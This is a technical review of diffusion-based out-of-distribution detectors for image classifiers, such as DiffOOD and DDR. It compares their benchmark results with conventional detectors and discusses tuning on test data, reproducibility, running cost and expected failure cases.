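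The inequality has one practical use. Kalita and Singh measured displacements on a set of unlabelled images and derived a margin above which a change of label is unlikely. At a guaranteed error rate of 5%, they certified 23% of test images as stable without perturbing them, and the guarantee held in every run. But the guarantee assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the unlabelled set, so it does not apply to OOD images. An overconfident OOD image would usually be certified anyway because its margin is large.

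The proof of redundancy also holds with "InD" and "OOD" in place of "right" and "wrong", and it covers DiffOOD's logit score, which is a norm of the displacement. Drift can therefore improve on the best use of the original logits only if InD and OOD images with the same logits respond differently to denoising. The one-feature class doesn't meet this condition. Its average drift is −0.86 · (x − 2), where x is also the original logit, so a detector could instead reject logits that are too far from 2 in either direction. The condition does hold when there is a correlated feature that the classifier ignores, because two inputs can share a logit of 2 while only the abnormal one drifts. The argument that drift adds new information therefore relies on perceptron bias and on the dependence between used and ignored features.

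To test directly whether the drift adds information beyond the original logits, one could group InD and OOD images by those logits, or at least by their margin, and compute the AUROC of the drift within each group. An AUROC near 50% would mean that the drift adds nothing. DiffOOD could still beat a standard score such as the maximum softmax probability, which may not make the best use of the original logits.

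Kalita and Singh expected perturbation to help when something has inflated the original confidence. They tested this with adversarial attacks, which make small, bounded changes to pixel values to cause misclassification. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing ordinary CIFAR-10 images from attacked or OOD ones, averaged over 14 classifiers. Feature displacement is how far the six operators move an image's features in the layer before the logits.

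| Detection score | Attack, up to 2/255 per pixel value | Attack, up to 8/255 | OOD: house numbers (SVHN) | OOD: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 37.0% | 2.3% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| Consistency, six operators | 82.9% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Consistency, noise operator only | 58.3% | 6.1% | 91.0% | 84.6% |
| Feature displacement | 91.4% | 88.8% | 76.8% | 81.1% |

The attacks made the classifiers so confident in the wrong class that softmax confidence did worse than guessing, but the attacked images remained sensitive to small changes. On the two OOD sets, the perturbations mostly did not improve detection. Adding faint noise beat softmax confidence on house numbers, but Kalita and Singh had not predicted this, and it did not happen again on CIFAR-100. Feature displacement, the measure most like DiffOOD's, was the best of the four on attacked images and the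 worst on OOD images.

An attacker who knows about the detector can also optimise for stability. A strong emphasis on stability, with a limit of 4/255, cut the AUROC of the consistency score to 9%. But only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of the attacks that weren't optimised for stability.

The closest parallel to diffusion denoising is slightly blurring noisy photographs, which removes some of the noise. The classifiers were badly overconfident on these photographs, and the response to blurring alone detected their errors with an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the margin. But when Kalita and Singh combined consistency and confidence in one model, consistency added 13 points of AUROC if they fitted the model to labelled images with the same kind of noise, and only 0.9 points if they fitted it to clean images.

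Unlike DiffOOD, these operators are not learned from the training data. When Kalita and Singh made all six stronger, the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 90.3% to 75.5%. A strong blur makes any photograph unusual, but a diffusion model trained on InD data can change an image a lot and still return one that looks ordinary.

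## What the experiments show

Liu and colleagues report that DiffOOD has a better average than six established detectors on each of three benchmarks. Most of its AUROC leads are small, and on individual OOD sets it loses about as often as it wins. DDR, which applies a similar comparison to ImageNet, also leads narrowly. There is even weaker evidence that the change in confidence is what detects OOD images, because the best ImageNet results rely on changes in the classifier's internal features.

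### DiffOOD on CIFAR and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 classifier and diffusion models that they trained themselves. For ImageNet, they used a pretrained ResNet-50 and a pretrained latent diffusion model. They tested each CIFAR classifier on five OOD datasets: the other CIFAR dataset, Tiny ImageNet, SVHN, Texture and Places365. The five for the ImageNet classifier were Species and iNaturalist (living things), Places365 and SUN (scenery), and Texture.

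None of the six baselines uses a diffusion model or retrains the classifier. Four of them matter most for the comparison:

- KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image.
- ViM combines features and logits.
- ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits.
- MLS is the maximum logit.

The table compares DiffOOD's averages over the five OOD sets with the best baseline average.

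| InD dataset | AUROC: DiffOOD | AUROC: best baseline | FPR@95: DiffOOD | FPR@95: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 92.2% (KNN) | 27.3% | 38.3% (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 80.9% (KNN) | 59.1% | 75.1% (KNN) |
| ImageNet | 91.7% | 90.1% (ReAct) | 36.2% | 38.2% (ReAct) |

DiffOOD has the highest AUROC in seven of the 15 pairings of InD and OOD data. It loses the other eight:

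| InD dataset | OOD set | DiffOOD | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.1% | 97.3% (ViM) |
| CIFAR-10 | Texture | 93.7% | 96.0% (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.4% | 79.2% (MLS) |
| CIFAR-100 | Texture | 80.6% | 87.4% (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 78.7% | 80.3% (MLS) |
| ImageNet | Texture | 94.8% | 97.4% (ViM) |
| ImageNet | Places365 | 88.9% | 91.9% (ReAct) |
| ImageNet | SUN | 93.0% | 94.4% (ReAct) |

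DiffOOD leads on average despite losing more than half of the pairings, because no single baseline is good everywhere. ViM always beats DiffOOD on textures, but has a mean AUROC of only 82.0% on ImageNet.

DiffOOD's lead over ReAct on ImageNet comes almost entirely from one OOD set, Species, where DiffOOD reaches 85.0% and ReAct 77.4%. Without Species, DiffOOD averages 93.4% and ReAct 93.3%. The preprint's abstract gives DiffOOD's Species result as 85.7%, but its results table gives 85.03%. The reported mean of 91.7% is consistent with the table, since a Species result of 85.7% would make the mean 91.9%.

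On CIFAR-100, DiffOOD leads in AUROC by less than 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues report standard deviations across OOD sets, not across repeated runs, so readers cannot tell from them whether a second run would reproduce such a small lead.

The improvements in FPR@95 are much larger, especially on CIFAR. Liu and colleagues attribute this to FPR@95's sensitivity to OOD images that the classifier labels with high confidence, which DiffOOD is designed to detect. But a large gain at one threshold with little gain in AUROC implies losses at other thresholds. With CIFAR-100 as InD and CIFAR-10 as OOD, DiffOOD has an FPR@95 of 71.5%, compared with 81.3% for the maximum logit, although DiffOOD's AUROC is almost three points lower. A user who doesn't need to accept 95% of InD images could therefore be better off with the maximum logit, which requires no extra computation.

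Misclassified InD images account for much of the difficulty on CIFAR-100. When Liu and colleagues kept only correctly classified test images as InD, DiffOOD's mean AUROC over the five OOD sets rose from 81.0% to 90.4%, and KNN's from 80.9% to 87.7%. KNN does not use the predicted label, so its gain suggests that misclassified images are unusual in themselves. DiffOOD's larger gain fits the expectation that a wrong label makes denoising change an InD image more. DiffOOD also detected misclassified images with an AUROC of 85.0%, slightly above KNN's 84.4%. In practice, nobody can remove misclassified images in advance, so 81.0% is the more realistic figure for DiffOOD.

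### Settings chosen on the test data

Liu and colleagues varied one component of DiffOOD at a time on CIFAR-10:

- **What to compare.** Changes in the logits or in the classifier's late features detected OOD images best. Changes in the pixels or in early features did relatively poorly.
- **Class label.** Denoising with a label beat denoising without one, by a wider margin on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Stronger guidance also helped.
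- **Noise level.** The best value of t was 300. On ImageNet it was 600.
- **Number of runs.** Results improved with more denoised counterparts, and four were enough.

These experiments support the main design choices, but Liu and colleagues apparently chose the settings on the test sets. The AUROC values are averages over the same five OOD sets used for the main CIFAR-10 results, and they mention no separate validation data. For ImageNet, they also tuned the cap on feature values and found that 0.3 worked best, whereas the best cap for ReAct was around 1.0.

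This probably makes the reported results somewhat optimistic. Users don't know in advance which OOD images a detector will receive, and a noise level that suits textures and house numbers may not suit those images. The maximum logit has no settings to tune, so it gets no such advantage. Tuning could explain DiffOOD's small leads of 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.1 on CIFAR-100, but it is less likely to explain the lead of almost eight points on Species.

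In its final settings for ImageNet, DiffOOD compares features instead of logits, so its 91.7% result is not a test of confidence drift.

### An outside run

In *DIFFGUARD*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested DiffNB using its official code. DiffNB, by Luping Liu, Yi Ren and two of their co-authors, also sums the absolute changes in the logits after denoising, and it appears to be an earlier version of DiffOOD. The table shows the results with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, and includes KNN to check whether the two groups evaluated detectors in the same way.

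| Detector and source | AUROC: CIFAR-100 | AUROC: Tiny ImageNet | FPR@95: CIFAR-100 | FPR@95: Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffOOD, Liu and colleagues | 90.5% | 92.9% | 36.0% | 28.5% |
| DiffNB, Gao and colleagues | 89.8% | 91.8% | 53.2% | 45.9% |
| KNN, Liu and colleagues | 89.6% | 91.5% | 52.2% | 46.4% |
| KNN, Gao and colleagues | 89.6% | 91.5% | 52.2% | 46.2% |

DiffNB's AUROC values are about one point lower than DiffOOD's, which is reasonable agreement for two versions of a method. Its FPR@95 values are about 17 points higher and no better than KNN's. A different evaluation procedure is unlikely to explain this gap, since the KNN results match almost exactly. Liu and colleagues may have improved the method between versions, or its performance near the 95% threshold may be hard to reproduce. No outside group has run the final version, so the large gains in FPR@95 rest on one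 group's report.

DiffGuard provides a second, partly independent test. On CIFAR-10 it uses the same diffusion model and the same summed change in logits as DiffNB, although on ImageNet it compares images instead. It generates the altered image differently, by first running deterministic denoising in reverse to turn the image into noise and then applying the class label only in the regions that influenced the classifier's prediction. Its average AUROC on the two OOD sets was 90.9%, compared with 90.8% for DiffNB and 90.6% for KNN. The change in logits can therefore match a good conventional detector such as KNN on small images, but neither implementation beats KNN by much.

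To test how much the predicted label matters, Gao and colleagues gave DiffGuard the true label for every InD image and a random label for every OOD image. Average AUROC rose from 90.9% to 98.4%, and FPR@95 fell from 49.1% to 7.5%. These results are an upper limit that no real system could reach, because assigning the labels required knowing which images were InD. A random label, such as "ship" for a picture of a wolf, also creates a more obvious mismatch than the label a classifier would probably choose, such as "dog". Still, the size of the improvement suggests that a more accurate classifier would help.

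### DDR on ImageNet

Fang and colleagues tested DDR only with ImageNet as InD, because they consider 32 × 32 images an outdated test for diffusion models. Their main comparison uses four OOD sets: Species, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. OpenImage-O contains 17,632 varied photographs. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 pictures of objects outside ImageNet's classes, chosen because they are hard to tell apart from InD images. The table shows results with a ResNet-50 classifier, averaged over the four sets.

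| Detector | Uses a diffusion model | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | No | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| ReAct | No | 79.2% | 57.5% |
| VRA | No | 82.0% | 54.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 84.3% | 60.7% |
| DDPM-OOD | Yes | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| LMD | Yes | 54.5% | 94.2% |
| DiffPath | Yes | 58.8% | 89.8% |
| DiffGuard | Yes | 76.6% | 79.4% |
| DDR | Yes | 84.7% | 51.9% |

VRA refines ReAct. Mahalanobis++ rescales features to a common length and then measures how far an image's features lie from the training features.

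The clearest result is that DDR outperforms the other diffusion detectors. DDPM-OOD, LMD and DiffPath do not use the classifier, and their AUROC is close to chance. DiffGuard uses the classifier to steer denoising but compares the resulting images visually, and does much better. DDR compares the classifier's responses and does better still. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that comparing pixels is a poor way to measure the change.

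DDR's lead over detectors without a diffusion model is much smaller. Its average AUROC is 0.4 points higher than Mahalanobis++'s, and VRA scores slightly higher than DDR on both iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. On ImageNet-O, DDR scores 69.1%, compared with 82.6% for Mahalanobis++ and 85.3% for KPCA, which uses a non-linear subspace of features to separate InD from OOD inputs. DDR is clearly ahead only on Species, with 80.2% compared with 77.5% for ReAct.

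DDR's lead over other detectors depends on the classifier. With DenseNet-121, another standard ImageNet classifier, DDR's average AUROC was 85.9%, almost six points above the best alternative. DDR's average AUROC changed little between the two classifiers, whereas Mahalanobis++ fell from 84.3% to 80.1% and ReAct from 79.2% to 72.7%. That stability may be useful to someone who cannot test many detectors on a new classifier.

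In a separate comparison, Fang and colleagues tested detectors on near-OOD and far-OOD sets. On near-OOD images, DDR had an average AUROC of 78.6%, compared with 77.3% for NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with energy. On far-OOD images, DDR had 95.8%, compared with 95.2% for VRA. Even the best detector, DDR, was unreliable on near-OOD images, accepting 74% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of InD images.

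### How much the change in energy contributes

Fang and colleagues also tested DDR's energy ratio and feature distance separately. The ratio compares overall confidence before and after denoising, so testing it separately is close to testing confidence change alone at ImageNet scale. The table gives the AUROC on each OOD set and includes the ordinary energy score, which needs no diffusion model.

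| Detection score | Species | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of x | 72.0% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 41.8% | 73.4% |
| Energy ratio | 71.4% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 40.1% | 71.8% |
| Feature distance | 72.4% | 90.8% | 81.7% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| Both measures (DDR) | 80.2% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 69.1% | 84.7% |

Dividing the ordinary energy score by the energy of x̂ made detection worse on all four sets, by about two points at most. Both scores did worse than guessing on ImageNet-O. One would expect this small difference if the energy of x̂ varied little from image to image, or varied for reasons unrelated to whether x was OOD, because the ratio would then be the ordinary energy score with some added noise.

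But the ratio is a poor substitute for DiffOOD's score, because it depends on the direction of the change and so misses overconfident OOD images. ImageNet-O consists largely of images that ordinary confidence scores fail to detect. A direct test would compare DiffOOD's logit score with the energy of x on ImageNet.

Combining the ratio with the feature distance raised the average AUROC from 80.8% to 84.7%. The AUROC rose on three of the sets but fell by nine points on ImageNet-O. Since the ratio behaves much like ordinary energy, combining the feature distance with the energy of x might have worked equally well. Fang and colleagues do not report that combination, so it isn't clear that denoising contributes anything to the energy part of DDR.

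The role of denoising in the feature distance is also uncertain, because DDR projects the features of x̂, which makes part of that distance depend only on x. Without the projection, DDR's average AUROC falls to 80.5%, below that of KNN, VRA, KPCA and Mahalanobis++, none of which uses a diffusion model.

The preprocessing may make the distance depend even more on x. Fang and colleagues cap the features of x̂ and rescale them to length 1 before the projection, but they leave the features of x unscaled. If the features of x are much longer than 1, the difference between the two will mostly reflect x. A cosine comparison avoids this problem because it depends only on the angle between the two feature vectors. Its average AUROC was 78.5%, so the features of x̂ probably carry useful information, but KNN reached 80.8% without denoising.

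One control could settle, for both measures, whether the detector needs to partially noise and denoise x itself. The detector would compare x with the denoised counterpart of a *different* image that received the same label. If detection stayed as good, a typical image of the predicted class would be enough.

Before combining the two measures, Fang and colleagues rescaled each by its smallest and largest values on the InD test images. This step uses no OOD data, and a separate set of InD images could easily replace the test images. But the rescaling affects the balance between the two measures, and they examined the weight λ on the same four OOD sets they used for the main results. A lead as small as 0.4 points could be due to such choices.

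### Which diffusion model to use on ImageNet

Fang and colleagues did not test DiffOOD, so its relative performance is hard to judge. But the two sets of experiments share a classifier architecture and three OOD sets, and ReAct's results are nearly the same in both, so a rough comparison is possible.

| Detector and source | Species | iNaturalist | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffOOD, Liu and colleagues | 85.0% | 97.1% | 94.8% |
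| DDR, Fang and colleagues | 80.2% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| ReAct, Liu and colleagues | 77.4% | 96.4% | 90.5% |
| ReAct, Fang and colleagues | 77.5% | 96.4% | 90.3% |

DiffOOD's reported result on Species is almost five points higher than DDR's. The difference could come from the score, the number of counterparts, the tuning or the diffusion model. Fang and colleagues reject latent diffusion models, the kind DiffOOD uses on ImageNet, because the autoencoder, which compresses an image before denoising and reconstructs it afterwards, was trained on much more than ImageNet. If its training data included objects from the OOD sets, those objects would not be entirely new to the system, and comparing it with detectors trained only on ImageNet would be unfair.

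It is less clear that this inflates DiffOOD's results. An autoencoder that has seen many kinds of object should reproduce an OOD image more faithfully, which would make the change in classifier confidence smaller and detection harder. The diffusion model does the denoising between compression and reconstruction, and its training has more effect on whether an unfamiliar animal turns into a familiar one. The objection therefore shows that the test was not strictly limited to InD data, but not that the score of 85.0% on Species is too high.

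Gao and colleagues tested DiffGuard with a pixel-based diffusion model trained on ImageNet and with a latent one. On the four OOD sets that Fang and colleagues used, the average AUROC was 76.6% with the pixel-based model and 71.0% with the latent one. The latent model did better on ImageNet-O and worse on the other three sets. However, the two versions also used different guidance methods and numbers of denoising steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder. Running DiffOOD with a pixel-based ImageNet model would answer the objection directly.

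### Contaminated OOD sets and NINCO

An OOD set is contaminated if some of its images show one of the classifier's own classes. High confidence on these images is correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Suppose 10% of an OOD set is contaminated, and a perfect detector gives those images the same distribution of scores as ordinary InD images. It ranks the other 90% correctly and these 10% correctly half the time, so its AUROC is 95% instead of 100%. Its FPR@95 is 9.5% instead of 0%, because it accepts 95% of the contaminated images. Wrongly flagging these images would improve a detector's score.

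ImageNet is especially prone to this problem because a photograph can easily contain an object from one of its 1,000 classes in the background. Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a near-OOD set of 5,879 images from 64 classes. People checked every image to make sure it contained no object from any ImageNet class.

On NINCO, Fang and colleagues report an AUROC of 83.0% for DDR, compared with 81.5% for VRA and 79.7% for energy. DDR's 1.5-point lead is larger than its 0.4-point lead in the main comparison, so contamination does not seem to explain its advantage. Its FPR@95 of 66.8% was the lowest of the detectors tested, but it still accepted two thirds of images known to contain nothing from the classifier's classes. DDPM-OOD had an AUROC of 49.6%, so contamination does not explain its failure on ImageNet either.

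Liu and colleagues state that they carefully filtered their OOD sets for overlap, but they did not test DiffOOD on NINCO, a set that people had checked image by image. This matters most for Species, where DiffOOD gained its lead on ImageNet. A result on NINCO would show whether that lead extends to other near-OOD data.

### Diffusion detectors on equal backbones

Diffusion detectors are hard to compare across papers because each may use a different network, different training data and different noise levels. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, gave several detectors the same diffusion models and counted how many times each had to run the network. They aligned noise levels across models by the ratio of image to noise, measured as

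λ = log(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t))

For example, λ is −0.41 when ᾱ_t = 0.4. (This λ is unrelated to DDR's weight.) In another model, a detector designed for that noise level would use the step with the same λ.

They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA (celebrities' faces) in turn as the InD dataset and tested each against four other datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 pairs for two families of diffusion model, improved-diffusion and EDM.

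| Detector | AUROC: improved-diffusion | AUROC: EDM | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 55.0% | 55.9% | 364 |
| GEPC | 61.6% | 77.4% | 8 |
| DiffPath | 77.8% | 79.2% | 10 |
| MSMA | 79.2% | 79.6% | 10 |
| CFS | 88.7% | 91.6% | 1 |

CFS, their own detector, adds a little noise to the image, runs the diffusion network once and records the activations at two points inside it. The score measures how far the average and spread of these activations are from their usual values on InD images. Reading the activations at only one point worked almost as well. GEPC checks whether the network's output stays consistent when the image is transformed, and MSMA uses the size of the density gradient at several noise levels.

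GEPC's AUROC changed by almost 16 points when only the diffusion model changed. This change is far larger than the leads of DiffOOD and DDR over their closest competitors, so ranking detectors by results from papers that used different diffusion models would be risky.

The comparison puts DDPM-OOD at a disadvantage, however. As a reconstruction method, it needs a diffusion model trained on the InD data, but all the detectors used models trained on CIFAR-10, even when the InD data were faces or house numbers. This mismatch occurred in eight of the 12 pairs. It affects CFS less because CFS learns its reference values from the InD images. Repeating the experiment with models trained on faces gave nearly the same ranking, but left the same mismatch for the other two InD datasets.

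The comparison shows that a diffusion network can provide a strong detection signal without producing a denoised image, though it did not include DiffOOD, DDR or any image classifier. The DUO detector of Javid and colleagues uses internal features in a similar way. To make a convincing case for confidence drift, experiments would therefore have to compare it with such detectors as well as with classifier-only ones.

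### Running cost

DDR takes about 2.3 seconds per image on an Nvidia 4090, a consumer graphics card. Fang and colleagues mention 1,000 diffusion steps alongside this figure, but that is probably the length of the model's training schedule. Running 1,000 steps in that time would leave only 2.3 milliseconds per step, which is implausibly fast for a large network working on 256 × 256 images. DDR's default of 24 denoising steps would leave about 96 milliseconds per step.

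ResNet-50 classified all 1,281,167 ImageNet training images in about 760 seconds on the same card, or 0.6 milliseconds per image. Generating one denoised counterpart takes 2.3 seconds, almost 4,000 times as long, so the 50,000 InD test images alone would need about 32 hours. DDR's remaining preparation, which finds the main directions in the training features, adds about half a minute.

DiffGuard's running times on an older data-centre card, the Nvidia V100, were of the same order or longer. Gao and colleagues report 20 seconds per image (0.05 images per second) for the pixel-based model with 60 steps, and about 1.9 seconds per image (0.53 images per second) for the latent model with 25 steps.

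Liu and colleagues give no timings for DiffOOD, but they name detection speed as a limitation. Classifier-free guidance requires two noise predictions per step, so with four counterparts and 50 steps for each, DiffOOD makes 4 × 50 × 2 = 400 predictions per image. The four runs are independent, so a large enough graphics card can process them together, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

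Using fewer steps reduces computing time almost in proportion, but it can make detection worse. Fang and colleagues found that DDR's results deteriorated with fewer steps because the generated images were worse. Gao and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 steps with their latent model and got the best AUROC at 25. They suggest that additional steps can strengthen the label's influence so much that InD images also become distorted. A moderate number of steps may therefore be best even when time is unlimited.

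Liu and colleagues suggest consistency models as a faster alternative, because they learn to turn a noisy image into a clean one in one or a few steps. Their output is meant to be a finished picture, unlike the provisional estimate of an ordinary diffusion model, so the classifier could still process it normally. If five steps were enough and each took as long as one of DDR's, producing a counterpart would take about half a second. Liu and colleagues left this for future work. The effect on detection would also need to be tested, since a faster model might preserve a different amount of the original image.

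Detectors that use the diffusion network's internal features avoid most of the computation. CFS runs the network once per image, and DUO is more than 30 times as fast as EigenScore, the strongest earlier detector in its main comparison. They are still slower than detectors such as energy and ReAct, which use only the classifier's output and features.

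## Inputs on which the method is expected to fail

DiffOOD misses an OOD input if denoising barely changes the classifier's response, and it wrongly flags an InD input if denoising changes the response a lot. A badly chosen noise level can cause both errors. Misses can also occur if the denoiser restores OOD images faithfully, or if a feature the classifier ignores is unrelated to the features it uses. Other errors would remain even with a suitable noise level and a good diffusion model, because of the image, the predicted label, or someone trying to defeat the detector.

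### OOD images with real class features

The method may miss an OOD image that has many features of the class it is mistaken for. Liu and colleagues expect denoising to expose an overconfident OOD image, such as a furry toy classified as a cat, because its class features are sparse and do not survive. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks but none for the large trucks in CIFAR-10. If a CIFAR-100 classifier labels one of these large trucks "pickup truck", the wheels, cab and windscreen are real evidence for that label. They are also consistent with what the diffusion model has learned about pickup trucks, so denoising can leave them unchanged. Only the cargo area has to change, and the logits may hardly change.

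The results are consistent with this mechanism, though it is an inference. With CIFAR-100 as InD, DiffOOD has its lowest AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 76.4%, almost three points below the maximum logit. Shared features are probably not the main reason DiffOOD trails there, because most of the gap closed when Liu and colleagues removed misclassified CIFAR-100 images from the test. DiffOOD rose to 85.7% and the maximum logit to 86.5%. Even then, CIFAR-10 remained the hardest of the five OOD sets for DiffOOD, as one would expect if resemblance to the training classes were itself a problem.

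DDR has the same difficulty on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues tested it on SSB-hard, which contains images from classes close in meaning to ImageNet's. DDR's AUROC of 74.2% was the best of the detectors they compared, but at the threshold where it accepts 95% of InD images, it also accepted 81% of the OOD images. At the same threshold, it accepted only 10% of texture images, which look nothing like most ImageNet classes.

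One possible remedy is to denoise each image twice, once with the predicted label and once with the second most likely label. An image of a pickup truck should change much less with the label "pickup truck" than with "bus", whereas an image of a lorry might change by similar amounts with both. This would double the computation, and the remedy would need testing on in-distribution images that are hard to classify.

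### Matching responses before and after denoising

The detector can also miss an OOD image that denoising transforms completely, if the new image produces the same response as the original. In the one-feature class described earlier, the average drift is −0.86 · (x − 2), so an OOD input with a logit near 2 has almost no average drift. Suppose OOD inputs have logits spread evenly between 0 and 6, and the detector flags an average drift larger than 1 in either direction. It then misses every OOD input with a logit between 0.84 and 3.16, which is 39% of them.

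Comparing all the logits makes a coincidental match less likely, because every logit has to match. But class-conditional denoising tends to produce a typical member of the predicted class, with typical logits, so an OOD image that already has such logits will match on all of them.

Some real images come close to this. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers were about as confident in their labels for striped textures as for InD images, and that logit-based detection scores did no better than chance on these textures. They did not apply denoising, so it's unclear how many of these textures a drift detector would also miss.

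The text documents that DDR's energy ratio missed in Fang and colleagues' examples are a clearer case. The classifier's overall confidence on a document was no lower than expected from the natural scene that replaced it, although the two images had almost nothing in common. Only the feature distance detected the documents. The feature distance failed on natural photographs, such as the cockatiel that became a hamster, because their low-level statistics closely match ImageNet's, and only the energy ratio detected those.

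These are selected examples, so they don't show how many images each measure catches alone. Flagging an image when either measure crosses its own threshold would catch both groups and stop one measure from outweighing the other, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### Confident mistakes and the effect of guidance

Class-conditional denoising could fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs that the classifier confidently mislabels. If the classifier is confident that a furry toy is a cat, the diffusion model receives the label "cat" and may return a picture of a real cat. The classifier is confident about that picture too, so its confidence does not fall. Stronger guidance makes this more likely because it steers denoising towards images that are clearly cats.

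In the one-feature class, denoising without extra guidance takes an overconfident OOD input from 6 to 2.57 on average, a drift of −3.43. If strong guidance added 2 to every output, that input would end at 4.57, a drift of only −1.43, while a typical InD input would go from 2 to 4, a drift of 2. The detector would then flag the typical InD input before the overconfident OOD input, because the InD input has the larger drift.

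Yet Liu and colleagues found that stronger guidance improved detection, and DDR also did better with a class label than without one. Guidance could still make confident mistakes harder to detect, because the reported AUROC is an average over all OOD images. Guidance keeps InD images in their class, which reduces false alarms and so helps detect every kind of OOD image. Suppose one OOD image in ten is a confident mistake. If guidance lowers the AUROC on those images from 80% to 60% but raises it on the rest from 90% to 94%, the overall AUROC still rises from 89% to 90.6%.

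Some evidence suggests that guidance does not usually confirm mistakes. DiffOOD's low FPR@95 on CIFAR suggests that it catches many of them, although the outside run of DiffNB did not show the same advantage. Comparing all the logits may help. A real cat usually gets a fairly high logit for "dog" as well, but a toy with a few cat-like features might not, so the logit vector can change even if the "cat" logit recovers. However, DiffGuard improved greatly when Gao and colleagues gave OOD images random labels and corrected the labels of InD images. This suggests that plausible wrong labels are a weak point, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the random labels.

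The test proposed earlier, which computes the AUROC of the drift among images with similar logits, could settle the question. It should be run on the most confident group of images, excluding misclassified InD images, at several guidance strengths and without a label. If the AUROC in this group falls with stronger guidance while the overall AUROC rises, guidance is confirming mistakes. If both rise, the concern is mostly theoretical.

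### Misclassified InD images

The method can also raise a false alarm when the classifier mislabels an InD image, because denoising then pulls the image towards the wrong class. When Liu and colleagues treated the misclassified CIFAR-100 test images as OOD, DiffOOD separated them from the correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 84.96%.

Their results also let us estimate how misclassified images compare with real OOD images. The CIFAR-100 classifier is right 78% of the time, so the AUROC for all InD images is 0.78 times the AUROC for the correctly classified ones plus 0.22 times the AUROC for the misclassified ones. The last column gives the AUROC for the misclassified images, calculated from this equation with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set.

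| Detector | Correct vs misclassified | All InD vs CIFAR-10 | Correct InD vs CIFAR-10 | Misclassified InD vs CIFAR-10 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffOOD | 85.0% | 76.4% | 85.7% | 44% |
| Maximum logit | 83.9% | 79.2% | 86.5% | 53% |
| KNN | 84.4% | 76.5% | 83.6% | 51% |
| ViM | 79.3% | 71.5% | 78.0% | 49% |

DiffOOD therefore tends to rate misclassified CIFAR-100 images as slightly more likely to be OOD than CIFAR-10 images. The inferred figure averages 48% for DiffOOD and 57% for KNN across all five OOD sets. No detector in the table separates misclassified InD images from CIFAR-10 images much better than chance, but the predicted label seems to make the problem somewhat worse for DiffOOD.

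Whether flagging misclassified images of known classes is a fault depends on how the detector is used. It is useful to a doctor who uses a classifier to read scans, because the doctor wants to know when a label is unreliable, and a wrong label is just as harmful if the disease was in the training data. But for a biologist who uses the detector to find new species, every flagged picture of a known species wastes time.

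Rejecting misclassified images helps the user only to a limited extent. Suppose a classifier is 78% accurate on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and the detector rejects the most suspicious 5%. Even if all 50 rejected images were misclassified, 170 errors would remain among the other 950, and accuracy would rise only to 82%. A user who mainly wants to catch errors would have to reject far more images. The maximum logit detects errors almost as well as DiffOOD and needs no diffusion model.

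Krumpl and colleagues show that a detector can be good at recognizing OOD inputs and still fail to recognize misclassified ones. They tested 21 detectors, none of them based on diffusion, on 56 ImageNet classifiers and measured OOD detection separately for correctly classified and misclassified InD images. The maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 90.7% with the correctly classified images and 67.7% with the misclassified ones. KNN's AUROC fell only from 89.1% to 84.0%. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers of the network, stayed at 89.7%, but its AUROC for telling correct from incorrect predictions was 50.0%, which is no better than chance. A detector like GRAM would suit the biologist better. Someone who wants both kinds of warning could run it alongside a confidence score and report the two results separately, which is not possible with a single drift score.

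### Rare, ambiguous and restyled InD images

A correctly classified image can also drift if it is an unusual member of its class, and averaging more denoising runs does not prevent this. For example, a diffusion model trained mostly on cats with fur may add fur to a hairless cat. A separate threshold for each class would help with classes that vary a lot as a whole, but not with a rare type inside an otherwise uniform class. Training the diffusion model on more pictures of the rare type would address the cause.

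Photographs with several objects pose a related problem. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but a picture labelled "desk" may also show a laptop and a mug. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the ImageNet pictures to which more than one label applied. Classifier predictions were much less certain for these than for other InD images, and logit-based scores separated them from a difficult OOD set with an AUROC of only about 60%. Denoising may also increase the drift on such pictures, although this is an inference. The label "desk" does not direct the diffusion model to preserve the mug, and if the mug disappears, its logit falls.

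Denoising is likely to sharpen a blurred photograph of a dog, because the diffusion model was trained on sharp ones. The classifier then becomes more confident, as it does when denoising turns an ordinary OOD image into a member of the class. Denoising could also turn a sketch of a dog into a photograph, with the same result. Neither the direction nor the size of the drift distinguishes a new kind of object from a familiar one in a new style. The main DiffOOD and DDR tests use ordinary test images as InD, so they don't measure how often this happens.

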